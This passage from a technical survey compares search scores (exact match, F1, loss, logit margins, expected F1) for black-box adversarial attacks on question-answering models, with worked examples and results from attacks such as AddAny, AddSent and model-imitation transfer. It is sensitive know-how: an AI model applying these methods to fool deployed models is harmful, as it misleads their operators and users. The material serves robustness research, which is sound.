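| Take a substitute at random | Either | That word with each substitute for "move" | Succeeds half the time |
| Change a word only if the score improves | Nothing | "city" with each substitute for "move" | Fails |

Each version uses ten queries, the same number as the search guided by probability. The second rule succeeds only because of the order in which the substitutes are listed, and it would fail if the list were reversed. A full greedy search that breaks ties at random would choose among five tied edits in its first round. Two of them, "shift" and "metropolis", lead to the working pair, so the search would succeed two times in five.

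These chances are high only because the example is so small. Suppose an error requires one particular substitute for each of $k$ words, each word has $T$ substitutes, and the search visits only those words. With random tie-breaking, it has to pick correctly for the first $k-1$ words. At the last word it tests every substitute, so it can't miss. Its chance of success is therefore

$$\frac{1}{T^{\,k-1}}.$$

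Suppose an attack has to change three words, only one substitute works for each, and exact match and F1 stay flat until all three are changed. With 50 substitutes per word, TextFooler's upper limit, the search has a 1 in 2,500 chance of guessing the first two correctly. A score that responds to every edit can guide those two choices, although a greedy search may still choose badly.

A search that accepts only strict improvements cannot build on an edit that leaves the score unchanged. TextFooler has this rule, and so does the version that Boreshban and colleagues adapted to question answering, which changes a word only if a substitute lowers the model's probability for the answer. Morpheus likewise requires the loss to rise. With EM as the search score, all three would test single changes to the original text and never combine two. If its first pass fails, Morpheus makes a second in reverse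 order to help it escape local optima, but on a plateau that pass would only repeat the same single changes.

Full greedy search, as Yoo and colleagues ran it, has no such rule, so on a plateau it would keep making arbitrary substitutions until the answer happened to change or no words were left to replace. It might well find an error this way, but probably with more edits than necessary, and each extra edit risks changing the question's meaning.

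### What partial credit adds

F1 can take values between 0 and 1, which might seem to solve the problem. If the prediction has $n$ words, the reference has $r$, and they share $c$, then precision is $c/n$, recall is $c/r$, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F1 = \frac{2c}{n + r}.$$

For a one-word reference such as "Prague", $r$ is 1 and $c$ is either 0 or 1. F1 is 0 if the prediction lacks the word and $2/(n+1)$ if it contains it once, which is 1 for a one-word prediction, 0.67 for two words and 0.5 for three. Like EM, F1 changes only when the model returns a different span. If the answer switches from "Prague" to "Gospić", F1 drops from 1 to 0, with no intermediate value to indicate that the switch was close. Longer references allow more values, but the returned answer still has to change first.

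When F1 does take an intermediate value, it can mislead the search. Suppose one edit leaves "Prague" as the top answer with probability 0.46 but raises "Gospić" to 0.44. Another makes the model return "Prague where he was to study" and leaves "Gospić" at 0.02. F1 is still 1 after the first edit but falls to 2/7, or 0.29, after the second, because the prediction has six words. A search that minimises F1 keeps the second edit, although the answer is still right and no wrong city is near the top, over the first, which almost produced a real error. The loss on the exact span "Prague" has a similar problem, since it also rises when probability moves to a longer span, but it would at least reflect the first edit.

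A strict success test keeps the search from counting such a change as an error. Under the 90% threshold of Boreshban and colleagues, a prediction that still contained "Prague" would need at least 20 words to count as an error. But the test doesn't change the edits that the search has already chosen.

Both metrics can fall a long way without any loss of correctness. In *SanSi* (2026), training with one kind of reward made a model's answers about twice as long, averaging 5.5 words instead of 2.6. EM fell from 32.5 to 9.6 and F1 from 39.5 to 29.1, while the share of answers that a separate grader marked correct went from 37.0% to 37.5%. Under another reward, a typical harmless addition was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates", which scores 0 on EM and 0.8 on F1. An attack guided by F1 could likewise lower the score just by making answers wordier.

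### When the metrics do give a signal

F1 guides the search most easily when outputs are long. If a prediction and its reference both have 30 words, F1 is $c/30$, where $c$ is the number of words they share, so replacing one shared word lowers it by about 0.03. An edit to the input is also more likely to change something in a 30-word output than in a one-word answer. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) relies on this kind of graded overlap in its reward for open-ended writing, which combines SQuAD's F1 (weight 0.6) with ROUGE-L (weight 0.4). ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

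A greedy attack can work with such a score in machine translation. Tan and colleagues ran Morpheus on English-to-French translation without access to logits, using BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, as the search score. On 3,003 sentence pairs, the attack lowered the BLEU score of a model called Transformer-big from 43.2 to 20.6. Random inflections lowered it only to 30.4, so BLEU was guiding the search. A similar metric based on characters, chrF, gave comparable results. Some errors changed the meaning as well as the wording. For example, after the attack changed two inflections, a sentence about Israeli warplanes was translated as one about Nicolas Sarkozy.

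Averaging over many questions also smooths the score. A searcher might want a single edit that harms many answers, such as a sentence added to every prompt, and the average then moves whenever any one of the answers changes. Automatic prompt search has the same structure with the opposite aim, since it looks for an instruction that improves a model's answers. According to *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026), most prompt optimisers that work through an API maximise

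$$\hat S(p, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,y) \in D} s\big(M(q; p),\, y\big),$$

where $M(q; p)$ is the model's output on question $q$ under prompt $p$, $y$ is the correct answer and $s$ is a metric such as accuracy.

With 50 questions, accuracy moves in steps of two percentage points, which may be too coarse to separate similar prompts. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of running a prompt search. One accepted every new prompt, while the other generated three at each step and accepted the best only if it improved accuracy on 50 validation questions. Selection brought no significant gain in the main tests, though it did help in a later variant on logic puzzles. Each configuration with selection had only five trials, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. Averaging over questions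 doesn't help a search that attacks one question at a time, because there is only one score to average.

### The cost of repeated sampling

A single question can still give a graded score if the model samples its answers at random. Each sample then matches the reference with some probability $p$, and the average EM over many samples approaches $p$. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) state in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the probability of the reference answer equals the expected value of a score that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Under SQuAD's normalisation, "prague" and "Prague." both count as matches, and $p$ is the total probability of all such strings.

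The average over $N$ samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Suppose the searcher wants to know whether "relocate" (0.64) or "shift" (0.58) does more damage. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36 + 0.58 \times 0.42}{N}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt N}.$$

With 100 samples for each word, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.069, which is more than the true gap of 0.06, and the search would prefer the wrong word about one time in five. For the gap to be twice the standard error, the searcher needs about 530 samples for each word. At that rate, the ten versions of the Tesla question would take 5,300 queries instead of ten. Smaller gaps need far more samples, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap. Near a probability of 0.6, a gap of 0.01 takes about 19,000 samples per version.

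Sampling is least useful when the model starts out confident. If it gives "Prague" a probability of 0.999, 100 samples will all be "Prague" about 90% of the time, and the score the searcher sees will be flat again. An extractive model, or a generative one that always takes the most likely token, returns the same answer every time a query is repeated, so sampling adds nothing. Averaging F1 over the model's whole output distribution avoids the sampling error, but it requires probabilities that a label-only searcher doesn't have.

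### Experiments that change only the score

A fair test of these arguments would run the same attack several times with the same allowed edits, changing only the search score. Such a comparison does not seem to have been published for word-level attacks on question answering. Jia and Liang, and Tan and colleagues, give the flatness of F1 as a reason for their designs, but they don't report a search that used F1 as its score. The nearest evidence comes from gradient-free searches that try to improve a model.

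*Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) describes one such search. It looks for a sequence of 50 vectors to put in front of the input of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, by repeatedly trying random variations and moving towards the better ones. When the study ran the same search with different scores on film-review sentiment and news topics, the loss on the correct label and a margin-based loss both worked much better than accuracy. The paper's explanation is that accuracy is too sparse to show a direction when there are few examples. Accuracy did worse even though each score was an average over 64 examples per class, far more than an attack on one question has.

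*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) tests its method, MeZO, on classification and question answering. MeZO shifts a model's weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and uses the difference in score to decide how to update them. The table gives results in per cent. The classification tasks use RoBERTa-large. SQuAD is scored by F1 and uses the 13-billion-parameter OPT, with MeZO tuning only a prefix to the input.

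| Task | Before tuning | Tuned on loss | Tuned on accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 35.5 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 50.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| TREC (question types) | 32.0 | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| SQuAD | 46.2 | 84.7 | 78.5 |

Optimizing the loss gave better results in every comparison, by less than one point on two tasks and by nearly 26 on TREC. On SQuAD, however, optimizing F1 still produced most of the improvement. *FZOO* (2025), a later method of the same kind, beat MeZO by 5.53% on average with F1 as its objective. Small changes to the weights can affect the answers to many training questions at once, so these searches could follow changes in the average score.

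A pilot for *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) made a similar comparison in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. A second model judged each output to set the reward. Using the logarithm of the judge's probability raised accuracy on maths and coding by 13.3 points on average, while using only its yes-or-no verdict raised it by 7.3. The pilot had one run for each reward, and on coding alone the verdict did better than the probability without the logarithm.

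Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a smaller difference on maths problems with short answers. When the model always chose its most likely token, training on log-probabilities gave success rates between 0.4 points lower and 3.9 points higher than training on right-or-wrong rewards. When the model sampled its answers, training on right-or-wrong rewards did better. Training used 32 sampled attempts at each problem, which gives even a binary reward some gradation. On long proofs, where the probability of reproducing the reference exactly is tiny, the model learned almost nothing from a reward equal to that probability but still learned from its logarithm.

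Partial credit does not always help training either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the peak exact-match rate during training was nearly the same with an F1 reward (21.9%) as with an exact-match reward (21.6%), although the F1 reward itself was much higher. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), a model learned to select the database columns needed to answer a question. A reward for exactly the right set improved selection by 2.7 points, while a graded reward improved it by only 0.8, possibly because the graded reward favoured plausible but incomplete sets. That graded reward was a hand-made measure of coverage and noise, not a loss, so the result is stronger evidence against partial credit than against log-probabilities.

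Prompt search provides the clearest evidence in favour of accuracy over log-probability. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, expected log-probability to give a finer signal among poor instructions. They generated 250 instructions for each of 24 tasks and checked whether accuracy or log-probability better predicted accuracy on test questions. Accuracy did, so they made it their default. *GFlowPO* (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,000 prompts on six classification tasks and got the same result on all six.

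One likely reason is that an average loss can depend heavily on a few questions. Suppose that with one prompt, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and one in a million on the tenth. It gets nine questions right, but its average loss is 1.48. With another prompt, it gives every correct answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. It gets every question wrong, but its average loss is only 0.92. Zhou and colleagues also compared whole instructions, some of them off-topic, which differ in accuracy far more than two versions of a question with one word changed. An attack on a single question has no other questions to distort its loss, and its accuracy can only be 0 or 1.

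## Loss-based search scores for question answering

An attack on a single question needs a search score that can change even when the model's answer stays the same. The simplest is the loss on the correct answer. In the successful search on the Tesla question, "Prague" starts with a probability of 0.90, a loss of 0.105. Replacing "move" with "shift" raises the loss to 0.545, and then replacing "city" with "metropolis" raises it to 0.892. EM changes only after the second replacement. The loss also ranks the substitutes for "move" that the search rejected, since "go" raises it only to 0.288 and "relocate" to 0.446.

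The loss rises exactly when the probability falls, so a search that only compares substitutes makes the same choices with either. The logarithm matters when a program combines several numbers, such as the token probabilities of a longer answer, or compares two answers with very unequal probabilities.

### Copied answers and written answers

For an extractive model, the search score is the training loss, which is the sum of the losses on the correct answer's start and end positions in the passage. The searcher needs to know these positions and the probabilities the model assigns to them.

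This loss depends on the answer's position in the passage rather than its words, so it can rise even when the answer text stays the same. For example, if a passage mentions Prague twice and the model switches from one mention to the other, the loss goes up. Summing the probabilities of every span whose text is "Prague" before taking the logarithm avoids this.

The loss is also sensitive to the exact boundaries of the answer. Suppose the start probability is 0.8 and an edit cuts the end probability from 0.9 to 0.3, because the model now gives "study" a higher probability of being the last word. The loss jumps from 0.33 to 1.43, but the answer only lengthens to "Prague where he was to study". Boreshban and colleagues ranked words in their experiments by the start probability alone, which doesn't reflect such changes. This kind of ranking would also miss a real error that begins at the right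 word, such as "5" in place of "5 million".

For a generative model, the searcher puts a reference answer after the question and gets the model's probability for each answer token, given the tokens before it. The search score is either the sum of the token losses, $L$, or their average over the answer's $m$ tokens, $L/m$. Both need probabilities for tokens the searcher chose, which a service may not return if it gives probabilities only for tokens its model generated.

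Dividing by $m$ makes no difference to the search when there is one reference answer, because the reference has the same number of tokens after every edit, but it can reverse the order of two edits when there are references of different lengths. In the example below, the references are "Prague" (three tokens, counting the end token) and "the city of Prague" (six), and the searcher scores each edit by the lower of the two references' losses.

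| | Summed loss of "Prague" | Summed loss of "the city of Prague" | Lower sum | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Second edit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The second edit does more damage when measured by the sum, but the first does more when measured by the average. The sum gives the right ranking in this case, though by a small margin, since the two references have a combined probability of 0.47 after the first edit and 0.45 after the second.

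### Probabilities close to 1

Models are often almost certain of an easy answer, and then a small drop in its probability $p$ barely changes the loss. When $p$ is close to 1, $-\ln p$ is roughly $1 - p$, so an edit that lowers $p$ from 0.9999 to 0.9998 raises the loss by only 0.0001. The log-probability of a rival answer can change much more. If the same edit raises the probability of "Gospić" from 0.00005 to 0.00015, its log-probability rises by ln 3, or about 1.1.

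Logits can separate two edits even when a computer rounds both probabilities to the same number. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the logit for "Prague" is 20 higher than the other answer's after one edit and 18 higher after another. The probability of "Prague" is then 2 billionths below 1 after the first edit and 15 billionths below 1 after the second. The common 32-bit number format rounds both to exactly 1, so the loss is 0 for both edits and the search can't use it to rank them. It can still rank them by the gap between the logits, which differs by 2.

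A searcher who receives log-probabilities can recover that gap, because they differ from the logits only by a shared amount:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j.$$

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used this identity to turn an attack that needed logits into a black-box one. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made the same substitution in a black-box attack on image classifiers. They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Their attack estimates slopes from small changes in the score, so it depends on the size of those changes. A greedy search only needs to rank the changes, so plain probabilities are often enough if the model reports enough digits.

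Some services round the probabilities they return. *JevBreak* (2026) describes how rounding to two or four decimals can turn an unlikely answer's probability into zero after every edit, so that the searcher sees a plateau and mistakes it for robustness.

### What the loss guarantees about exact match

A low enough loss proves that the answer has not changed. Under greedy decoding, a generative model writes its most likely token at every step. If the summed loss of the reference, end token included, is below ln 2 (about 0.693), then

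$$\prod_{t=1}^{m} P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) = e^{-L} > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No factor in this product can exceed 1, so every factor must be above one half. A token with more than half the probability is more likely than any other token, so the model writes the first reference token. The searcher measured the second probability in the context that now includes this token, so the model writes the second reference token too, and so on to the end of the answer. The output is identical to the reference, so EM is 1.

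Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) state this result for whole sequences in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where greedy decoding returns the most likely answer once that answer's probability exceeds one half. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the same threshold to single tokens in *How LoRA Remembers?*, a study of how language models memorise text, and call the corresponding loss, ln 2, the critical loss.

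The argument also applies to extractive models. If the span loss is below ln 2, the correct start and the correct end each have probability above one half, so no other span can score higher. But a model that can abstain may still return "no answer" if the threshold for answering is high.

An attacker can use the bound to make fewer queries to a generative model. Scoring a reference and generating an answer are often separate calls, and the generation call is unnecessary while the loss is below 0.693. This works only with greedy decoding, since a sampled answer may differ from the reference even when the loss is low.

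An average loss below 0.693 does not guarantee that every target token is the model's top choice. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99, their average loss is 0.31, but another token may have a probability of 0.5 in the first position. Xu and colleagues found models with an average loss near zero that got almost no tokens right, because one early mistake changed the context for everything after it. In their tests on random text, a single position accounted for 28% of the failures. A typical SQuAD answer is far shorter than those texts, so it has fewer tokens to offset one token's high loss in the average.

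A summed loss above ln 2 doesn't mean that the answer has changed, either. A token with a probability of 0.30 has a loss of 1.20, but it is still the most likely token if the alternatives are seventy tokens at 0.01 each. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a summed loss of 1.05, and the model still writes all ten. In the Tesla search, "town" raised the loss to 0.755, but the model still answered "Prague".

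But no higher threshold would be safe, because a token with a probability of 0.499 has a loss of 0.695, and greedy decoding would pick a rival at 0.501 instead. With longer answers, greedy decoding can also miss the answer that the model considers most likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such cases exist when the best answer has a probability of one half or less. For example, "Prague" might have a probability of 0.45, while eleven answers that begin with "the" have 0.05 each. The first token is then "the", with a probability of 0.55, although "Prague" is nine times as likely as any of those eleven answers.

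At the other extreme, a very high loss on one token guarantees that the output differs from the reference, because a token less likely than the average token in the vocabulary can't be the most likely one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this applies to any loss above ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A loss between 0.693 and 10.8 isn't enough to tell whether the model will write the token.

Exact match fails as soon as one token is wrong, so the closest continuous score is the loss of the worst token:

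$$L_{max} = \max_{t} \big[-\ln P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big].$$

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) average this score over a dataset and use it as a continuous equivalent of exact match. They wanted to know whether sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models come only from all-or-nothing grading.

The largest token loss can prove that the answer is unchanged in more cases than the summed loss can. Three tokens with probability 0.6 each have a summed loss of 1.53, which is too high for the guarantee, but a largest loss of 0.51, which is low enough. However, using the largest loss as a search score can create small plateaus. If "Pra" is the least likely token at 0.6, an edit that lowers "gue" from 0.95 to 0.65 raises the sum but leaves the largest loss unchanged.

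### The lead over the strongest rival

A loss shows how much probability the correct answer has lost but not where that probability went. Imagine two edits that both lower "Prague" to 0.50. After one, twenty other cities have 0.025 each, and after the other, "Gospić" alone has 0.49. The loss is 0.693 both times, but the second edit has almost caused an error. A margin score registers the difference:

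$$m(x) = \ln p(a^* \mid x) - \max_{a \neq a^*} \ln p(a \mid x).$$

The margin is 3.0 after the first edit and 0.02 after the second. The searcher tries to lower the margin, which reaches zero exactly when the most likely answer changes. No single loss value marks that change. To compute the margin, the searcher needs the probabilities of both the correct answer and its strongest rival.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same margin without the logarithms to attack models that choose from a fixed set of options and return a probability for each. The two versions can rank edits differently. If one edit leaves "Prague" at 0.90 and "Gospić" at 0.08, the plain margin is 0.82 and the log margin is 2.42. If another leaves "Prague" at 0.80 and its nearest rival at 0.04, the margins are 0.76 and 3.00. A search for the lowest plain margin would choose the second edit, which took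 more from the correct answer, while a search for the lowest log margin would choose the first, which strengthened a rival.

Some attacks ask for more than a bare change of answer. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, minimise

$$\max\Big(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big),$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label. This reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by $\kappa$, and further gains then earn nothing. Their attack uses gradients, but a greedy search can use $\kappa$ in its stopping rule. Hu and colleagues stop searching once an edit has pushed the answer 0.1 past the boundary. This leaves some room for variation between runs, since the model they attacked could return different decisions for identical requests.

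In question answering, the highest-scoring alternative to the correct answer is often another version of it. If the reference answer is "Prague", an extractive model's top alternative may be a longer span that contains "Prague". A searcher who wants a different city can restrict the alternatives to spans that share no words with the reference.

A generative model has no list of rivals to check, because it could write any string. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, compare tokens instead of whole answers. Their attack on translation and summarisation tries to change every word of the output, so it minimises a sum over positions:

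$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big(-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big),$$

where $s_t$ is the original word at position $t$. The limit of $-\epsilon$ stops the attack from gaining anything more at a position where a rival is already well ahead.

In question answering, changing one token can be enough, so the natural score is the smallest lead at any position:

$$\min_{t} \Big[\ln P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \max_{y \neq a_t} \ln P(y \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\Big].$$

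Under greedy decoding, the model writes the reference exactly if this value is positive and something else if it is negative, so it settles the cases that the ln 2 bound leaves open. To compute it, the searcher needs the most likely alternative token at each position. That alternative may be harmless. For example, if "the" overtakes "Pra" as the first token, the model may be about to write "the city of Prague".

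### Expected F1

Expected F1 gives partial credit to answers that overlap with the correct one. It is the average F1 of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar F(x) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid x)\, F1(a, a^*).$$

Jia and Liang use it as the search score for AddAny, choosing at each step the word that lowers it most. Suppose the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.6, "Gospić for Prague" 0.3 and "Gospić" 0.1. Their F1 scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the expected F1 is

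$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.75.$$

The table compares this starting point with two edits that each move 0.3 from "Prague", one to the longer span and the other to "Gospić".

| | "Prague" | "Gospić for Prague" | "Gospić" | Loss on "Prague" | Expected F1 | Log margin over "Gospić" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| Moved to the longer span | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
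| Moved to "Gospić" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.45 | −0.29 |

The loss is the same after both edits, but a search using either expected F1 or the margin over "Gospić" would choose the edit that makes the model name the wrong city. If every alternative to a one-word answer has an F1 of 0, expected F1 equals the probability of the correct answer, so a search using it chooses the same edits as one using the loss.

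Computing expected F1 requires the model's whole output distribution. This is manageable for an extractive model. A 100-token passage has 5,050 possible spans, but their probabilities all come from 100 start and 100 end probabilities. A generative model can produce too many strings to list, so the searcher has to estimate expected F1 from samples or from the few most likely answers.

The score also shares F1's faults. The answer "Gospić for Prague" gets half credit even though it names two cities and only one is right, and a search can lower the score just by making the model's answers wordier.

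### When the loss rises and the answer is still right

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. An edit might lower "Prague" from 0.90 to 0.50 while raising "the city of Prague" from 0.05 to 0.45. The loss on "Prague" then rises from 0.105 to 0.693, a larger increase than when "shift" replaced "move" in the successful search. Yet the model is just as likely as before to name the right city. Moving probability to an alias such as "Praha", the city's Czech name, could have the same effect.

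The direct remedy is to score several references together. If $R$ is a set of acceptable answers, the combined loss is

$$L_R = -\ln \sum_{r \in R} p(r \mid x).$$

With both wordings in $R$, the total stays at 0.95 and the loss at 0.051, so the search gains nothing by keeping the edit. A generative model has to score each reference separately, so testing each edit takes more computation. No list of references will contain every acceptable wording.

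*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a way to tell when unlisted wordings could change the ranking of the top two listed answers. If the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between those two answers, no synonyms among them could reverse the order. For example, if "Prague" has 0.55, "Gospić" 0.20 and everything else 0.25, "Gospić" would reach only 0.45 even if all the other strings were ways of saying it.

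The error at the end of the Tesla search is less certain by this test. The model gave "Gospić" a probability of 0.45 and "Prague" 0.41, which leaves 0.14 for all other answers. If other names for Prague received more than 0.04 of that and other names for Gospić received none, the correct city would still have the higher total probability. But the model would return "Gospić", so the attack would have found a real, though narrow, error.

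Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which reweights each answer by how likely it is in that kind of task without the particular question. This would not change how a search ranks edits by the loss on one reference, because the correction is the same for every edit. It could change a margin score, because a common word and a rare place name would get different corrections, so a different rival might score highest.

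A single token can also dominate the sum. The next table compares two edits using the two-token spelling of "Prague": one makes the model likely to keep writing after the answer, and the other makes the answer itself less likely.

| | "Pra" | "gue" | End token | Summed loss | Sum without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Longer reply likely | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.86 | 0.56 |
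| "Pra" weakened | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.26 |

The summed loss is higher for the edit that makes a longer reply likely, and almost all of the increase comes from the end token. After that edit, the model might write "Prague, in January 1880", which is correct. The edit that makes "Pra" less likely brings the model closer to naming another city, but it scores less than half as much. Scoring by the largest token loss also wrongly ranks the longer-reply edit higher, at 2.30 against 1.20.

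Leaving out the end token reverses the preference. But the score then ignores whatever the model adds after the answer, and the ln 2 guarantee covers only the beginning of the reply. A searcher can still omit the end token from the search score and grade the complete reply in the success test.

### One score to search, another to stop

Most attacks keep the search score separate from the success test. AddAny, for example, stops when the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. The same division is standard in attacks on images. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and note that most such attacks optimise either cross-entropy (the loss on the correct label) or a score built from differences between logits. The usual success rate counts the inputs that mislead the model within a set limit on the size of the change.

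The search has to apply the success test to every edit it tries, not only the one with the highest loss. For example, one edit might leave "Prague" with a probability of 0.40 and its nearest rival with 0.35, while another leaves "Prague" with 0.45 and "Gospić" with 0.50. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the answer wrong. Hu and colleagues rank edits first by whether they make the answer wrong and then by the search score, so their search would keep the second.

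They also compared the full search with a single attempt on 465 pairs of a question and an attack method. The first edit proposed by a language model changed 13.1% of the correct answers, and the full search changed 43.2%. The search tried many more edits, so the score that guided it can explain only part of the difference.

The search score can work against the success test when the test is strict. In the pseudocode of Boreshban and colleagues, the search lowers the probability of the model's current answer, so it targets the correct answer only until the model's answer changes. If an edit changes the answer from "Prague" to "Prague where he was to study", F1 does not fall far enough to pass their test. The search then lowers the probability of the longer answer, which can return the model to "Prague". Scoring edits against the original reference answer throughout would avoid this.

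A score can also be applied too late to guide the search. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) presents QA-Attack, which edits the passage instead of the question. It ranks the passage's words using both how much deleting each one lowers the log-probability of the answer and attention weights, which reflect how strongly a model links one word to another. It then tries replacing the top-ranked words one at a time and, among the replacements that change the answer, picks the one with the largest gain in the summed logits of the answer's words. The attack therefore never uses that sum to build on an edit that has not yet changed the answer.

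Raw logits are also a poor basis for this last choice, because their sum can change while the probabilities stay the same, and because longer answers have more logits to sum. Log-probabilities would fix the first problem but not the second.

Neither the search score nor the success test detects whether an edit has changed the correct answer, and a loss-guided search tends to select such edits. Replacing "city" with "country" in the Tesla question, for example, would probably raise the loss on "Prague" more than any substitute that preserves the answer, because a good model should stop answering "Prague". The constraints have to exclude these edits beforehand, or a reviewer has to remove them afterwards. Hu and colleagues prompted the language model that proposed their edits to preserve the correct answer, then used other language models to check the results. The check removed 2,216 of 7,802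 altered inputs, or 28%.

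## Experiments on reading-comprehension models

Researchers have run searches like these since 2017 on reading-comprehension models, which answer a question about a given passage. Most of the experiments below target small, older models such as BERT. Even QA-Attack, which appeared in a journal in 2025, tested models released years earlier. The attacks also differ in what they edit, how many queries they make and when they stop, so if one attack lowers F1 more than another, that doesn't prove it had the better search score.

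### Adding words to the passage

Jia and Liang's AddAny attack adds ten words to the end of the passage and leaves the question unchanged. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, then visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1. It stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no words with the reference. If three passes over the string fail, it adds four new random strings and searches all five for three more passes.

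The eight-word Tesla question gives up to 28 candidates for each of the ten positions, so one pass over a string takes up to 280 queries. Three passes over one string and three more over each of five strings take up to 5,040 queries in total.

The added text is gibberish, made largely of words from the question. Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, give an example for the question about Warsaw's "Polish monumental theatre". Adding the string "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main" makes a BERT model answer "land main" instead of "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre".

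Jia and Liang ran AddAny on 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. They attacked two models of the time, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble of several. Average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

| Model | F1 before attack | After AddSent | After AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
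| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 2.7 |

BERT was no more resistant. When Nizar and Kobren ran AddAny directly on BERT-base, F1 fell from 89.9 to 5.9.

AddSent, Jia and Liang's other attack, needs no probabilities and only a few queries. It first changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then picks a false answer of the same type as the real one and uses about 50 hand-written rules to turn the altered question and false answer into a statement. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others reject unsuitable sentences. The attack tries each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

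One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. AddSent added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the BiDAF ensemble answered "Jeff Dean". Across the four models, 96.6% of the wrong answers under AddSent came from the added sentence.

BiDAF chooses the start and end of its answer independently, so the end sometimes moved to the added sentence while the start stayed where it was. In 5.0% of its errors under AddSent, the single BiDAF model returned more than 29 words, longer than any reference answer in the development set. A span that long may still contain the right answer, in which case the F1 would be above zero and AddAny would keep searching.

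Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on passages with sentences of this kind added, which raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the front of the passage and used different false answers, F1 was only 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers.

### Stopping at the first wrong answer

AddAny's strings are much less effective on models they weren't made for. In Jia and Liang's tests, F1 averaged 6.7 on the model each string was made for and 51.0 on the other three. AddSent's sentences lost little of their effect on other models, where F1 averaged 36.1, compared with 31.3 on the original model.

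Nizar and Kobren treated their target, a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD, as label-only, so they needed strings that would transfer to it from another model. To build an imitation of the target, they sent it about 87,600 questions, as many as SQuAD has in its training set, and trained a second BERT-base model on the answers. The questions were nonsense, made of random words from a Wikipedia paragraph with a word such as "where" in front. The imitation still reached an F1 of 83.6 on real SQuAD questions, compared with the target's 89.9.

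The imitation supplied the probabilities that AddAny needs. Nizar and Kobren ran the search on it and then tried the finished passages on the target, so the search itself used no target queries. They compared two stopping rules. One was AddAny's own, which ends the search when the top answer has an F1 of 0. The other ends it only when all of the imitation's $k$ most likely answers do:

$$\max_{s \in S^k} F1(s, s^*) = 0,$$

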